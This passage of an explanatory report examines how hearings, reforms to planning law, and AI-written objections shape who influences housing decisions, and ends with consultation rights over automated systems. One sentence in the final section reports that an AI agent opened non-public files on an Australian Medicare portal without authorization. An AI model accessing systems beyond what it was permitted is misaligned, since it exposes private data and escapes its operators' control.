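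| What happens | Sites | Homes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer never applies | 30 | 1,200 |
| Developer withdraws the application | 10 | 400 |
| Board refuses the project | 1 | 40 |
| Board approves a smaller building | 30 | 300 |
| Board approves the original plan | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,940 |

The board approves 98 percent of the projects it votes on, yet the city loses nearly half of the 4,000 possible homes. Refusals account for about 2 percent of the loss. In a city where neighbors have no influence, a board might also approve 98 of 100 projects, all at full size, so we can't distinguish the two cities by their approval rates alone.

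The losses in the table could also be higher than those in a real city. A developer who expects to give up ten homes may ask for 40 while planning to build 30. The neighbors would then appear to have removed homes that nobody intended to build. Developers who avoid one site may build elsewhere in the city. Some applications fail because interest rates rise or a lender pulls out.

Researchers could settle part of this with city files by recording the number of homes in each project's first drawings, following the project to a permit or a withdrawal, and comparing discretionary projects with by-right projects of the same size. By-right plans also shrink because of engineering problems or rising costs, so the comparison would need to measure how much more plans shrink under discretionary review. Interviewing developers soon after a withdrawal would help separate the effect of neighbors' objections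 from that of financial trouble.

Planning records don't include projects that were never proposed, but the sizes of proposed projects may show whether review deterred larger ones. Los Angeles requires planning review at 50 homes, so many 49-home projects and very few with 50 or 51 would suggest that developers were building less to avoid it. The pattern might be faint, since about three-quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes go through planning review anyway, usually because the developer requests a variance. Researchers would need to look at projects without variance requests.

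Even a clear pattern at 50 homes would reflect developers' wish to avoid the whole review. To isolate the effect of public comment, a city would have to keep the review and change only the hearing. For instance, it could randomly assign each site a notice distance of 300 or 1,000 feet, mail notices to everyone within that distance, and count the homes developers eventually built there.

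## Laws that removed, moved or reweighted hearings, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, California and British Columbia ended hearings for some housing, England and New York City gave decisions to different officials, and Texas made it harder for neighbors to raise the number of votes a rezoning needs. Most of these changes are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on building.

### Approval without a hearing

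California's Senate Bill 35 (SB 35), passed in 2017, requires cities that fall behind their state housing targets to approve certain apartment buildings by right. *Streamlining Multifamily Housing Production in California* (Manji and Finnigan 2023) lists the main conditions. The site must be in a built-up area, and either 10 or 50 percent of the homes must be affordable, depending on which targets the city has missed. A developer can't use the law to demolish housing that anyone has rented in the past ten years.

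According to San Francisco's planning department, these projects need neither a public hearing nor neighborhood notification. But Native American tribes have a right to be consulted. Before a developer can formally apply, the city must notify tribes connected with the area. The tribes have 30 days to accept an invitation to consult, and the law sets no limit on how long the talks may last.

Moira O'Neill and Ivy Wang compared 49 projects that could use SB 35 with similar projects that five cities and counties had approved from 2014 to 2017. The table gives median approval times for the two largest cities, taken from *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024), a summary by the study's sponsor, The Pew Charitable Trusts.

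| City | Similar projects, 2014 to 2017 | Projects under SB 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | About 7 months (11 projects) | 2.7 months (18 projects) |
| San Francisco | More than a year (1 project) | About 4 months (9 projects) |

Approvals also sped up in Berkeley, but the results for Oakland and Los Angeles County were unclear. The numbers are small, and nearly all the SB 35 projects in the table were entirely affordable housing. Los Angeles's Transit Oriented Communities program, which began in 2017, may also have helped.

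Manji and Finnigan counted 156 projects, with more than 18,000 homes, that had used the law or were trying to between 2018 and 2021. That total covers proposed homes, including some still awaiting approval, and cities would have allowed some of them anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023) nevertheless credited the law with helping to get thousands of homes built.

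Interviews with planners, developers, lawyers and state officials suggest that developers mostly used the law where local officials already wanted the housing. When residents complained, officials could reply that they had no choice under state law. In less welcoming cities, developers often avoided using the law because they needed to stay on good terms with the council and sometimes wanted funding from it. So the law may have had the least effect in the places where neighbors had the most influence.

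SB 35 did help in some disputes. In Sebastopol, a developer of farmworker housing started in the ordinary approval process in 2019 and switched to SB 35 in 2022. In Burbank, the city council named itself the design review board and rejected a townhouse project. The city approved a modified version after a lawsuit and a notice of violation from the state.

### San Francisco after the hearings

A 2023 law, SB 423, extended SB 35 by ten years and made it more useful for market-rate projects with some affordable homes. San Francisco became the first city subject to the new rules in June 2024. Most housing projects there would no longer need planning commission approval, so opponents could not appeal that approval to the Board of Supervisors, according to GlobeSt's *Over-the-Counter Project Approvals Triggered in San Francisco* (2024). The change was expected to cut the average approval time from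 two years to under six months.

The planning commission also gave up some of its own power. Under Mayor London Breed, it voted 4 to 3 to let the planning director approve projects that use the state density bonus, which allows a larger building in return for some affordable homes. 48 Hills' *Planning Commission agrees to end public input on many housing developments* reports that the mayor's four appointees outvoted the supervisors' three. The outlet, which opposed the change, expected nearly every market-rate developer to use the bonus and so avoid a commission vote.

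Construction did not surge. In the months before the June 2026 election, The Frisc's *SF's fast-track housing era is here. Where are all the homes* counted 80 projects, with more than 7,200 homes, that the city had approved or was processing under SB 423 and similar laws. The first project to use SB 423, a tower of up to 20 stories on Market Street, had not broken ground. Likely reasons for the slow start included high interest rates and lenders' wariness of San Francisco.

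Developers also still had to get building permits after planning approval, and ending a hearing does not shorten that stage. In March 2026 the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026) put the median processing time at 280 days.

The new laws also did not end every dispute. Developers still have to present fast-track projects to the planning commission for discussion, although it has no vote. At least twice, neighbors used a loophole to appeal fully affordable projects to the Board of Supervisors. The board rejected the appeals, but they delayed the projects.

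### Commenting on the plan instead of the building

British Columbia adopted a broader ban in November 2023. Bill 44 forbids municipalities from holding a public hearing on a rezoning for a mainly residential project that fits the official community plan, which sets out where and how a place should grow. The council still votes on the rezoning, and residents can still write to its members. The council must still hold a hearing when it adopts or changes the plan.

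This moves the public argument to an earlier stage, which could change who takes part. In the example of the forty neighbors, one building saved each renter only $50, so no renter had reason to spend $100 to attend. A plan that allowed a hundred such buildings might save each renter $5,000. With the same 5 percent chance of changing the result, each renter's expected benefit would be $250, the same as each neighbor's.

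But the chance would probably be much smaller, because many more people can comment on a citywide plan. The savings would also arrive over many years, and the renter might move in that time. Homeowners, meanwhile, can look up their street on the map and see how tall the buildings next door could be.

The evidence is mixed on whether a plan draws less opposition than a nearby building. Hankinson's surveys suggest it should, but by a neighborhood group's count, most comments on Mayor Lurie's zoning plan for San Francisco opposed it. The supervisors passed the final version 7 to 4. A plan may therefore draw as much opposition as a building, but officials may be freer to override it because no single neighborhood elects a majority of them.

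A better test would compare people who comment on a city's general plan with those who comment on individual projects in the same city. The Massachusetts researchers couldn't do this because they left out comments on zoning changes. A fair comparison would also separate people who came to talk about one site from people interested in the whole plan.

### Giving the decision to someone else

In England, councils decide most planning applications by judgment, even when a proposal fits the local plan. Professional planning officers decide some applications, and committees of elected councillors decide others, often after hearing from residents. Each council used to choose which cases went to committee. Some sent an application there if it received a certain number of objections. Mondaq's *The National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* lists this among the practices that councils now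 have to change.

A national scheme of delegation took effect on October 31, 2026. Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that officers must now decide most applications to extend a house or to build one to nine homes on a site smaller than half a hectare. Neither objections nor a request from the local councillor can send these applications to a committee. Officers will also normally decide larger projects, which go to committee only if a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that they raise a significant issue.

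Residents keep their right to be consulted through written comments, but in many cases they can no longer bring an application before elected councillors by gathering enough objections. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister said the scheme would bring "greater consistency and certainty" about who decides.

The national scheme of delegation will change only a small share of decisions. Officers already decided about 96 percent of applications, a proportion that had barely changed since 2014, according to Foot Anstey's *The National Scheme of Delegation*. The remaining 4 percent could still include a large share of new homes, because applications can range from a bathroom extension to three hundred houses.

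The UK government consulted on the scheme, and many respondents objected to the whole idea. The government's *Planning committee reform* (2026) reports 611 responses, including 333 from individuals and only 22 from developers. The respondents were as self-selected as the speakers at a housing hearing, but their numbers did not give them a veto. Officials changed some details and delayed the start by a month, but kept the scheme.

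Womble Bond Dickinson's *Are You Ready For The National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026), published two days after the start date, noted that several councils had voted against putting the scheme into effect. Bedford Independent's *Central Bedfordshire Council reluctantly adopts controversial national planning rules* (2026) reported that Central Bedfordshire had agreed to it by mid-November despite a backlash from councillors. The government must publish a review by October 31, 2028. In *Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact* (2026), the Local Government Association asks for it in 2027.

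New York City voters made a similar change in November 2025, but theirs took power from City Council members, who had usually deferred to the member whose district contained a proposed project. For some affordable housing and some modest zoning changes, the new rules transfer the council's approval role to the mayor's appointees, according to City & State New York (2025).

If the council rejects or changes other affordable housing proposals, a new appeals board can reverse the decision if two of its three members agree. According to Ballotpedia's *New York, New York, Question 4, Affordable Housing Appeals Board Charter Amendment*, the members are the mayor, the council speaker and the president of the borough where the project would be built. Residents can still speak at hearings of their community boards, the city's local advisory bodies, but persuading one council member is no longer enough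 to stop these projects.

All three housing measures won at least 56 percent of the vote in the unofficial count, according to amNewYork's *Housing advocates welcome ballot proposals*. The City Council and several unions opposed them. Like the Massachusetts referendum on Chapter 40B, this was a vote on general rules rather than a specific project nearby. Mast's study of ward elections gives some reason to expect more housing when one district's member has less control, though he studied a change that gave members more control.

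### A weaker protest petition in Texas

Texas kept its hearings but changed how much neighbors' objections count. Its 1927 version of the 1920s model act included the protest petition. If owners of 20 percent of the land within 200 feet of a proposed rezoning signed a protest, approval needed the votes of three-fourths of the whole council. Supporters of reform called this a "tyrant's veto", while opponents feared that homeowners would lose their say in important local decisions, according to Community Impact's *Texas lawmakers move to shift zoning power away from neighbors* (2025).

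The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 24* (2025) raises the threshold to 60 percent when a change would allow more housing. Even if neighbors reach it, the change needs only a majority of all council members. The table shows the effect for a nine-member council and a site surrounded by forty equal lots, ignoring streets.

| | Before September 2025 | Since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nearby land whose owners must sign | 20% | 60% |
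| Lots needed, out of forty | 8 | 24 |
| Council votes needed after a valid protest | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Neighbors now have to collect three times as many signatures, and a successful protest has very little effect. It still matters if council members are absent. With seven present, four votes might normally be enough to pass the change, but after a protest it needs five.

The old rule still applies in some cases. Owners of 20 percent of the land inside the proposed change can trigger the three-fourths vote, and so can neighbors if a rezoning would allow a factory or a shopping center. Neighbors can no longer use a petition against a citywide change that allows more housing. Austin homeowners had successfully argued in court that the old law let them protest the city's rewrite of its whole zoning code.

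The law also improves notice. Cities with home-rule charters, which include most large Texas cities, must now post a sign at least two feet by four feet at or near a site proposed for rezoning. Tenants, who may not get a letter addressed to the owner, can see the sign.

A lobbying group for Texas cities and an influential conservative think tank both supported the change, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Researchers could test its effect by comparing residential rezonings, which the new threshold covers, with commercial ones, which the old rule still covers. They would need to count new applications as well as votes, since the old rule may have discouraged developers from applying.

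### Choosing residents by lot, and letting tenants vote

Governments can also keep consulting the public but change who takes part. In 2024, Burnaby, a city next to Vancouver, brought together about forty residents chosen by lot to advise on its plan for growth to 2050. Such a group, called a mini-public, can include renters and young people in proportion to their share of the population, and its members have time to study the plan before they give an opinion.

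Vancouver had already tried this in its Grandview-Woodland neighborhood, after residents protested against proposed towers near a transit station. In 2014 and 2015, a citizens' assembly of 48 people drew up recommendations for the area's plan. The organizers balanced the group by age, sex and whether members rented or owned. The assembly accepted more housing but wanted lower buildings around the station than the city council later allowed.

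That result suggests that a more representative group can share some of the neighbors' objections, which is consistent with Hankinson's surveys. It is only one case, and lotteries do not remove self-selection entirely. Most invited households did not volunteer, so those that did may have cared more about development than their neighbors.

London requires ballots for some redevelopments of housing estates, which are large groups of homes that councils and housing associations often let at low rents. Since July 2018, a landlord who wants the mayor's funding to demolish such homes and build at least 150 new ones has had to win a vote of the residents. Tenants and owners who live on the estate can vote, as can private renters there who have been on the council's housing waiting list for at least a year. Before the vote, the landlord must publish an offer explaining what homes it will build and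 on what terms residents can return.

These residents nearly have a veto, since few landlords can rebuild an estate without public money. Yet they have approved the great majority of plans put to a vote. Unlike most neighbors at an American hearing, they stand to get a new home if the project goes ahead, though they also have to live with years of noise and move at least once.

The ballots show that people with the power to stop a project may choose not to use it when the project also benefits them. This doesn't mean that every neighborhood would vote for more housing if offered enough. Landlords can wait to hold a ballot until they expect to win, spend heavily on campaigning, and let residents believe that the alternative is more years of leaks and broken elevators. People who live across the street from the estate can object to the planning application but have no vote.

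### What would be lost without hearings

Tenants in San Francisco have used hearings to protect themselves from eviction and demolition. SB 35 and SB 423 do not apply to sites with recently rented homes, but this exclusion works only if someone knows that tenants lived there. Theresa Flandrich, a tenant organizer, told the planning commission that activists had given it evidence of past tenancies when landlords tried to hide them. She said the city had no reliable way to find such tenancies on its own.

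48 Hills is sympathetic to the activists, but Manji and Finnigan also found that planners had trouble establishing whether anyone had rented a building. A complete register of rented homes would protect tenants better than a hearing, because it would cover those with no organizer to speak for them. Until a city has one, it could notify past and present tenants and let them submit evidence without giving everyone nearby a chance to argue about the building's height.

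Some tenants also oppose new apartments because they fear that nearby rents will rise, the reason Hankinson gave, but studies since his have mostly found that new buildings lower nearby rents. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed found that large new buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by about 6 percent compared with rents slightly farther away. In San Francisco, Kate Pennington found that rents within 100 meters of new buildings fell by about 2 percent, and that the risk of nearby renters having to move to a poorer neighborhood fell by 17 percent.

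Pennington used fires to find sites where construction had become more likely for reasons unrelated to local demand. This makes it less likely that her results just reflect where developers choose to build. But Anthony Damiano and Chris Frenier found that new buildings in Minneapolis raised rents in the cheapest apartments nearby while lowering them in more expensive ones. So tenants' fears have some basis, although the evidence as a whole points the other way. None of these studies shows that tenants are safe if the developer demolishes the building they live in.

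Homeowners can lose money too. Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade found that apartment buildings that received a federal tax credit for low-income housing lowered house prices within about a tenth of a mile by 2.5 percent in higher-income areas with few minority residents, but raised them by 6.5 percent in low-income areas. A 2.5 percent loss on a $600,000 house is $15,000, three times the loss assumed in the forty-neighbor example.

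Defenders of hearings can argue that a loss of that size deserves more weight than someone else's $50 gain. A citywide vote would count the two people equally, while a hearing lets the one with more at stake explain why the decision matters. This is a reasonable argument for listening to neighbors, but a hearing is a poor way to add up gains and losses, because the board would see forty angry neighbors and no renters whichever total was larger. If each neighbor lost $15,000, together they would lose $600,000, less than the renters' gain of $1 million. If each lost $30,000, they would lose $1.2 million, and the building would do more harm than good.

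Hearings also leave out some of the people who care most, because future tenants rarely know which building they will live in. A family living in a car, for example, may want an apartment more than any neighbor wants to block one.

### Whom residents want to hear from

Many people seem comfortable giving established residents priority. *Who Should Make Decisions* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 13,619 people in 57 American cities who should get priority to speak at a public meeting about a housing development in their neighborhood. Respondents could choose up to five of twelve kinds of people.

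The table shows how often they chose homeowners and renters, among respondents who received no extra information.

| | Long-time resident | Moved in two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 76.4% | 38.8% |
| Renter | 50.9% | 23.2% |

Long residence mattered more than owning a home. Respondents chose long-time renters more often than homeowners who had bought two years earlier. About 45 percent chose the manager of the development company, 13 percent chose a homeless person who wanted to live in the neighborhood, and 10 percent chose someone from a nearby city who hoped to move there.

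The researchers also ran an experiment in which they told some respondents that speakers at public meetings are disproportionately white, male, older and homeowners. This raised the share who chose at least one renter by 2.7 percentage points, from 61 percent. It lowered the share who chose a neighborhood association representative by 3.1 points but had no clear effect on support for hearing from homeowners, whom 87 percent of the comparison group chose. Telling people about the representation gap is therefore unlikely to create much demand for closing it.

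The sample came from an online panel and roughly matched the cities' combined population by age, sex, race and education, but it did not represent each city separately. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that most residents don't want everyone to have an equal say over land use. That conclusion goes further than their question, which asked who should get priority to speak, not whose opinion should decide the outcome.

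A respondent could want a long-time homeowner to speak first and still want the board to approve the building. A separate Pew survey of more than 5,000 adults nationwide in 2023 found that 86 percent wanted local governments to use "a quick and clear process" for building permits. The question did not mention hearings, so the result doesn't show whether people would give them up for faster decisions.

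## Objections and summaries written by AI, 2023 to 2026

While governments were changing who decides on new housing, AI was making it easier to object. To write a good planning objection, people used to have to read the plans, find the local policies that applied and leave out complaints that officials had to ignore. Someone with a chatbot can skip most of that work. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic technology charity mySociety, lists planning objections among the activities that this effort used to limit, because people didn't take part if they thought the process was slow or needed expertise.

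### Longer letters, and more of them

British companies now sell software that helps people object to planning applications. The law firm Pinsent Masons described one service, Objector, whose website offers to analyze an application and rank the possible objections by impact. If the software finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a package that includes letters, reports, video and speeches. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, reported that several such tools were on the market by November 2026.

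Councils in England report a growing number of AI-written comments on planning applications and local plans, according to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. Some are too long and cite policies or court cases that don't exist. Haycock adds that many people used to sign a single letter, but can now easily send the same or a similar letter many times.

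The Guardian reported similar problems across British public bodies in November 2026. According to a summary of that report in UA.News, *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, Deborah Evans, head of Lawyers in Local Government, said complaints to councils used to average about two pages and most were now ten times longer. Her estimate covers complaints about parking fines and uncollected rubbish as well as development, so it may not hold for planning objections.

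If it did hold, forty objections would grow from 80 pages to 800. At two minutes a page, a planning officer would need about 27 hours to read them instead of less than three. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, in the newsletter longwall, points out that officers can't skip the bad ones because they have to read and record every comment, whatever its merit. AI could therefore help neighbors delay a building even without improving their arguments.

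But people also use the tools to write valid complaints. The leader of Newport City Council in Wales said that valid complaints thought to be AI-assisted had risen by 90 percent, and invalid ones by 77 percent (Thomas, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). These were complaints to the council in general, and it is hard to tell from a letter whether AI helped write it.

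The Planning Advisory Service, which advises English councils, addressed its guidelines to AI platforms. The guidelines set a length of 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an application, forbid invented policies and automated mass submissions, and exclude property values, which planners may not consider. A chatbot that followed them would steer a homeowner worried about the price of the house toward traffic or design. Homeowners rarely mentioned money at hearings even before AI, and researchers who read comments for motives may now learn even less.

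The same thing seems to be happening in other public services. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked AI to a rise in the number or complexity of requests. The cases include British consultations on local plans. The researchers started with 2,288 services and dropped the others, mostly because no credible source had publicly attributed a change to AI. In 87 percent of the cases they kept, people used AI to write text with little effort. The method cannot show how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

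### What objectors have to declare

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals and examines local plans in England, has issued three versions of its guidance on AI. The table is based on Haycock's comparison of them.

| Version | What the Inspectorate asked of people who used AI |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Name the tool, its sources, the date of use and what it created or altered; label AI content in the document itself |
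| February 2026 | Give a short statement, including the tool's name, instead of labeling the content; take responsibility for its accuracy |
| September 2026 | State what AI was used for and how, and identify the paragraphs or images affected; describe the checks made; take responsibility. No need to name the tool |

The Planning Inspectorate's current guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, applies to deliberate uses such as drafting an objection, summarizing a report or generating an image, and doesn't require people to declare a spellchecker. The guidance includes a sample statement from a resident who used AI to understand a transport assessment and draft a reply. In 1965, Davidoff wanted antipoverty funds to buy poor residents this kind of technical help. A chatbot provides it almost free, though it may get the facts wrong.

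The guidance is not binding, but an inspector may treat improper use of AI as unreasonable behavior and order that party to pay costs, and officials examining a national infrastructure project can reject a comment that hides its use of AI. Yet Haycock reports that the AI-written submissions his firm sees from the public carry no declaration. The Planning Inspectorate's *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications*, a reply to an information request of October 2024, when the first guidance was only a month old, says that the Inspectorate had recorded no declared use of AI in applications for consent to construct works since that January. Counting declarations would probably miss much of what people write with AI.

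In June 2026, Wales's planning body reminded residents that they might have to explain their written comments at a hearing or inquiry, and could face cross-examination.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

None of these British accounts shows that AI-written comments changed a decision. A 2025 campaign in Southern California is better documented, but it concerned air pollution rather than housing, and it is still unclear what AI did in it.

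The South Coast Air Quality Management District proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. An item on the board's agenda usually drew a handful of comments, but this one drew tens of thousands of emails. In June the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules.

Public records and district staff confirm that more than 20,000 of the opposing comments came through a company called CiviClick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

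Those five people chose to reply, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of disputed emails would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The district said it had too few answers to draw a conclusion.

Most of the other details come from people with an interest in how the campaign looked. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for it, including in a sponsored article that said it had left the district's staff "reeling". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which would mean about 4 percent of them sent a message. After the Los Angeles Times published its story, he told the paper that AI had not written the letters. He suggested the three people might have forgotten about them, and cited confidentiality agreements when asked how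 the company had produced the comments.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the newspaper the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the district's spokeswoman would not comment on that. Klink said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, and one board member attributed her vote to the cost to households. The emails could have changed the result by persuading only two members.

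Levitt also organized a crowd when it wanted to build on Long Island, but officials could see the veterans who came to the hearing. The air board could not tell how many of the 20,000 people listed as writing to it knew that they had. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

### When a comment costs one dollar

In the example of the forty neighbors, the renters stayed home because attending cost $100 and each could expect to gain only $2.50. Suppose AI cuts the cost of commenting to $1.

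| Cost of taking part | Chance of changing the result | Neighbor's expected benefit | Renter's expected benefit | Who takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 percent | $250 | $2.50 | Neighbors |
| $1 | 5 percent | $250 | $2.50 | Everyone |
| $1 | 1 percent | $50 | $0.50 | Neighbors |

At first, all 20,000 renters have reason to write, and they outnumber the neighbors 500 to one. But one letter among 20,000 probably has less influence than one among 40. If the crowd cuts each person's chance of changing the result to 1 percent, a renter who spends a dollar on a letter can expect to gain only 50 cents and gives up, while a neighbor can still expect to gain $50.

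But if the renters then stop writing, each remaining letter is more likely to change the decision, so some renters have reason to write again. Writing is worthwhile for a renter if a letter has at least a 2 percent chance of changing the decision, and for a neighbor if the chance is at least 0.02 percent. Suppose the chance is 5 percent with forty letters and falls in proportion as the number grows. It reaches 2 percent at a hundred letters, so sixty renters would write along with the forty neighbors. The board would then receive a small majority of letters in favor of the building, written by 0.3 percent of the renters who would benefit.

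That result depends on officials continuing to take seriously short comments that take little effort to write. If they discount anything that looks AI-written, the chance could stay below 2 percent even when few people write, and only the neighbors would bother to comment.

The one-dollar cost also leaves out the work of learning about the building. An abutter gets a letter, but a renter across town may have to look through planning notices. If that takes an hour worth $20, the total cost is $21 and the renter stays silent. AI could do this search too, and Schmitz and colleagues include such monitoring among the things AI agents might do for people. In nearly all the cases they found, however, people used AI only to write.

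Remote access had already made it easier to take part, and when California cities ended it, researchers found no clear change in who spoke. This is only a weak reason to doubt that easier participation will bring in different people. The California test could have missed a moderate change, and callers still had to wait for their turn to speak. AI could also make a written comment take much less time and effort than a Zoom call, so little that commenting would be worthwhile for the $2.50 each renter expects to gain.

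### Who uses AI to comment

No one appears to have published a count of people who use AI to comment on housing. Even for complaints to other public bodies, estimates of how many are AI-assisted are mostly guesswork. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly complaint figures from a dozen British authorities that investigate complaints. The overall trend was upward, but none of the authorities seemed to have formally analyzed how much of the increase was due to AI.

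The closest measurement comes from a survey of 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, reported in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233, or 16.3 percent, had asked an AI chatbot for help with it. People in a legal dispute usually have a lot at stake, so they are more like the forty neighbors than like the renters who would each save $50.

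Renters do use AI tools when their own homes are involved. *AI-generated complaints are arriving, and we are not prepared* (Capener, 2026), a Welsh housing officer's account, describes tenants who use AI to write complaints that cite housing law and legal deadlines. This takes them minutes, when it once would have taken an afternoon with a solicitor. But a tenant who uses AI to get damp treated may have no interest in a proposed building across town.

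Researchers could look for a change without knowing which letters AI wrote. They could match the names on written planning comments to voter and property records, as the Massachusetts researchers did with speakers, and compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release. They could then ask the same commenters in a survey whether they had used AI. If renters' share of the comments rose most among people who said they had, that would be fairly good evidence that AI was narrowing the representation gap.

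### How governments are coping

The quickest way to reduce the number of comments is to make commenting harder again. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done this in 14 of their 84 cases, and they expect measures such as fees and compulsory appointments to work in most cases. They object that such measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people the most. In the example, a $5 fee would stop all the renters from commenting but none of the neighbors. Checking identities and limiting each person to one comment would be fairer. This would prevent anyone from sending a hundred letters and would price no one out, but it would not make the letters shorter.

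In 21 of the cases, governments used AI tools to handle the extra work. England's housing ministry has tested AI summaries of responses to local plans with planning authorities including Greenwich, Hull and Milton Keynes. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), on the ministry's blog, reports efficiency gains of about 90 percent. Greater Cambridge's planning service let people opt out of AI analysis. About 5 percent did so in its latest consultation, and staff analyzed their responses by hand.

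A fast summary can still leave out the most important comment. Haycock notes that one good point can affect a planning decision more than a hundred poor arguments. In the Cambridge, Massachusetts, case, only one neighbor had an eighty-year history with a leaning house next to the site. Software that ranked comments by frequency might have put parking first and the house last. Partly for this reason, the Planning Inspectorate requires English councils that summarize comments with AI to send it the originals as well.

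AI can also summarize comments for residents. VoicesView, which Yan and colleagues tested in Ann Arbor and Seattle, uses recordings of 110 council meetings held in those cities from 2023 to 2025. When a user types in a subject, a language model drafts an imaginary comment about it, and the software finds the ten real comments most similar to the draft. A model then summarizes those ten comments, with links from each claim to the original comment and video of the speaker. In the researchers' tests, searching with a draft comment raised the share of relevant results from 49 to 84 percent.

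In the fall of 2026, the 72 participants used VoicesView for a median of about seven minutes and took the follow-up survey two days later. The share who knew their city's rule on what people may discuss during public comment rose from 53 to 74 percent, and the share who felt their own voice was heard in local decisions rose from 28 to 46 percent. But the share who thought commenters could influence the council hardly changed, going from 49 to 51 percent. The researchers had expected this because the tool did not show how councils voted.

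Participants felt more heard after reading what others had said, although they had told the council nothing. Arnstein criticized officials for giving residents the experience of taking part without any power, and a city could use a tool like this to do the same. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants were much like the people who already speak at meetings: most were white and had degrees, and nearly two-thirds had lived in their city for more than ten years.

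England is also testing AI on the planning applications themselves. In June 2026, Inside Housing reported that three councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, were trying a prototype the government developed with Google DeepMind and other companies. It sorts householder applications, summarizes key information and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. Householder applications are for changes to an existing home, such as a loft conversion, and make up nearly 70 percent of all planning applications. The government hopes to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four and, if the trial succeeds, to use the system nationwide by 2027.

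Loft conversions add few homes, so any effect on housing supply would come mainly from giving officers more time for larger projects. A qualified officer must review and approve every assessment, and under the national scheme of delegation that officer usually decides the application alone. If the AI overlooked a neighbor's warning about drainage and the officer relied on its assessment, the neighbor would have no committee meeting at which to raise the point again.

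## Existing rights to be consulted about automated systems, 1972 to 2026

An AI agent, which carries out tasks itself, may act without waiting for an official's approval, unlike the planning software on trial in England. The first argument for a right to be consulted before an agent acts is that agents act quickly.

### A mistake carried out perfectly

Suppose a manager at a property company tells an AI agent to send eviction notices to every tenant on a list of people two months behind on rent. The manager attaches last month's list by mistake, and the agent sends notices to everyone on it, including 400 tenants who have since paid. The company is the principal, the party whose instructions the agent follows. The tenants are affected parties, because they bear the consequences without having given any instructions.

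A clerk who sent 20 notices a day would need 20 working days to send all 400. If the first angry tenant called on the third day, the company would have sent at most 60 notices and could stop there. The agent sends all 400 before anyone opens the first one. The tenants never had a legal right to object in advance, but the clerk's slower pace gave most of them a chance to do so, which the agent removes.

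The company can withdraw a notice and apologize, but payments sent to the wrong account and records that an agent has deleted are harder to recover. The case for consulting people first is therefore strongest when an action is hard to undo and the people affected know something the principal has missed. In this case the tenants had such information, since each could have produced a bank statement.

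If one list in a hundred contains such a mistake, a week's consultation also delays the other ninety-nine without any benefit. A company could catch some mistakes with less delay by having the agent check each list against the latest bank records.

A duty to consult would do nothing about actions that nobody authorized, because someone has to know an action is planned before they can consult anyone about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Nobody had authorized this, so nobody would have known whom to notify or what to tell them. Limiting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does address that danger more directly.

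### From notice to veto

European law gives some people a say before an organization uses an automated system. The main examples are Germany's *Works Constitution Act* of 1972, the data protection rules in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the impact assessment in *Article 27* of the EU's AI Act of 2024, as published by the AI Act Service Desk. The table places their provisions on the ladder of rights used earlier for neighbors.

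| Provision | Operative words | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | "perform an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights" | Below notice: affected people need not hear of it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Inform workers that they "will be subject to" the system | Notice |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | "shall seek the views" of data subjects, "where appropriate" | Comment, with exceptions |
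| Works Constitution Act, section 90 | "consult the works council in good time" | Comment |
| Works Constitution Act, section 87 | "right of co-determination" | Between delay and veto |

### German works councils

Employees elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. Section 87 gives the council co-determination over "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. An employer must therefore reach an agreement with the council before introducing software that records how quickly staff answer calls.

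If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair joins them. The chair votes only if the members' first vote is tied. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, and the employer pays the committee's costs.

The council can therefore delay the software and bargain over it, but can't block it permanently if the committee sides with the employer. The employer can't just listen to the council and then do what it wants, as a planning board can after hearing from neighbors.

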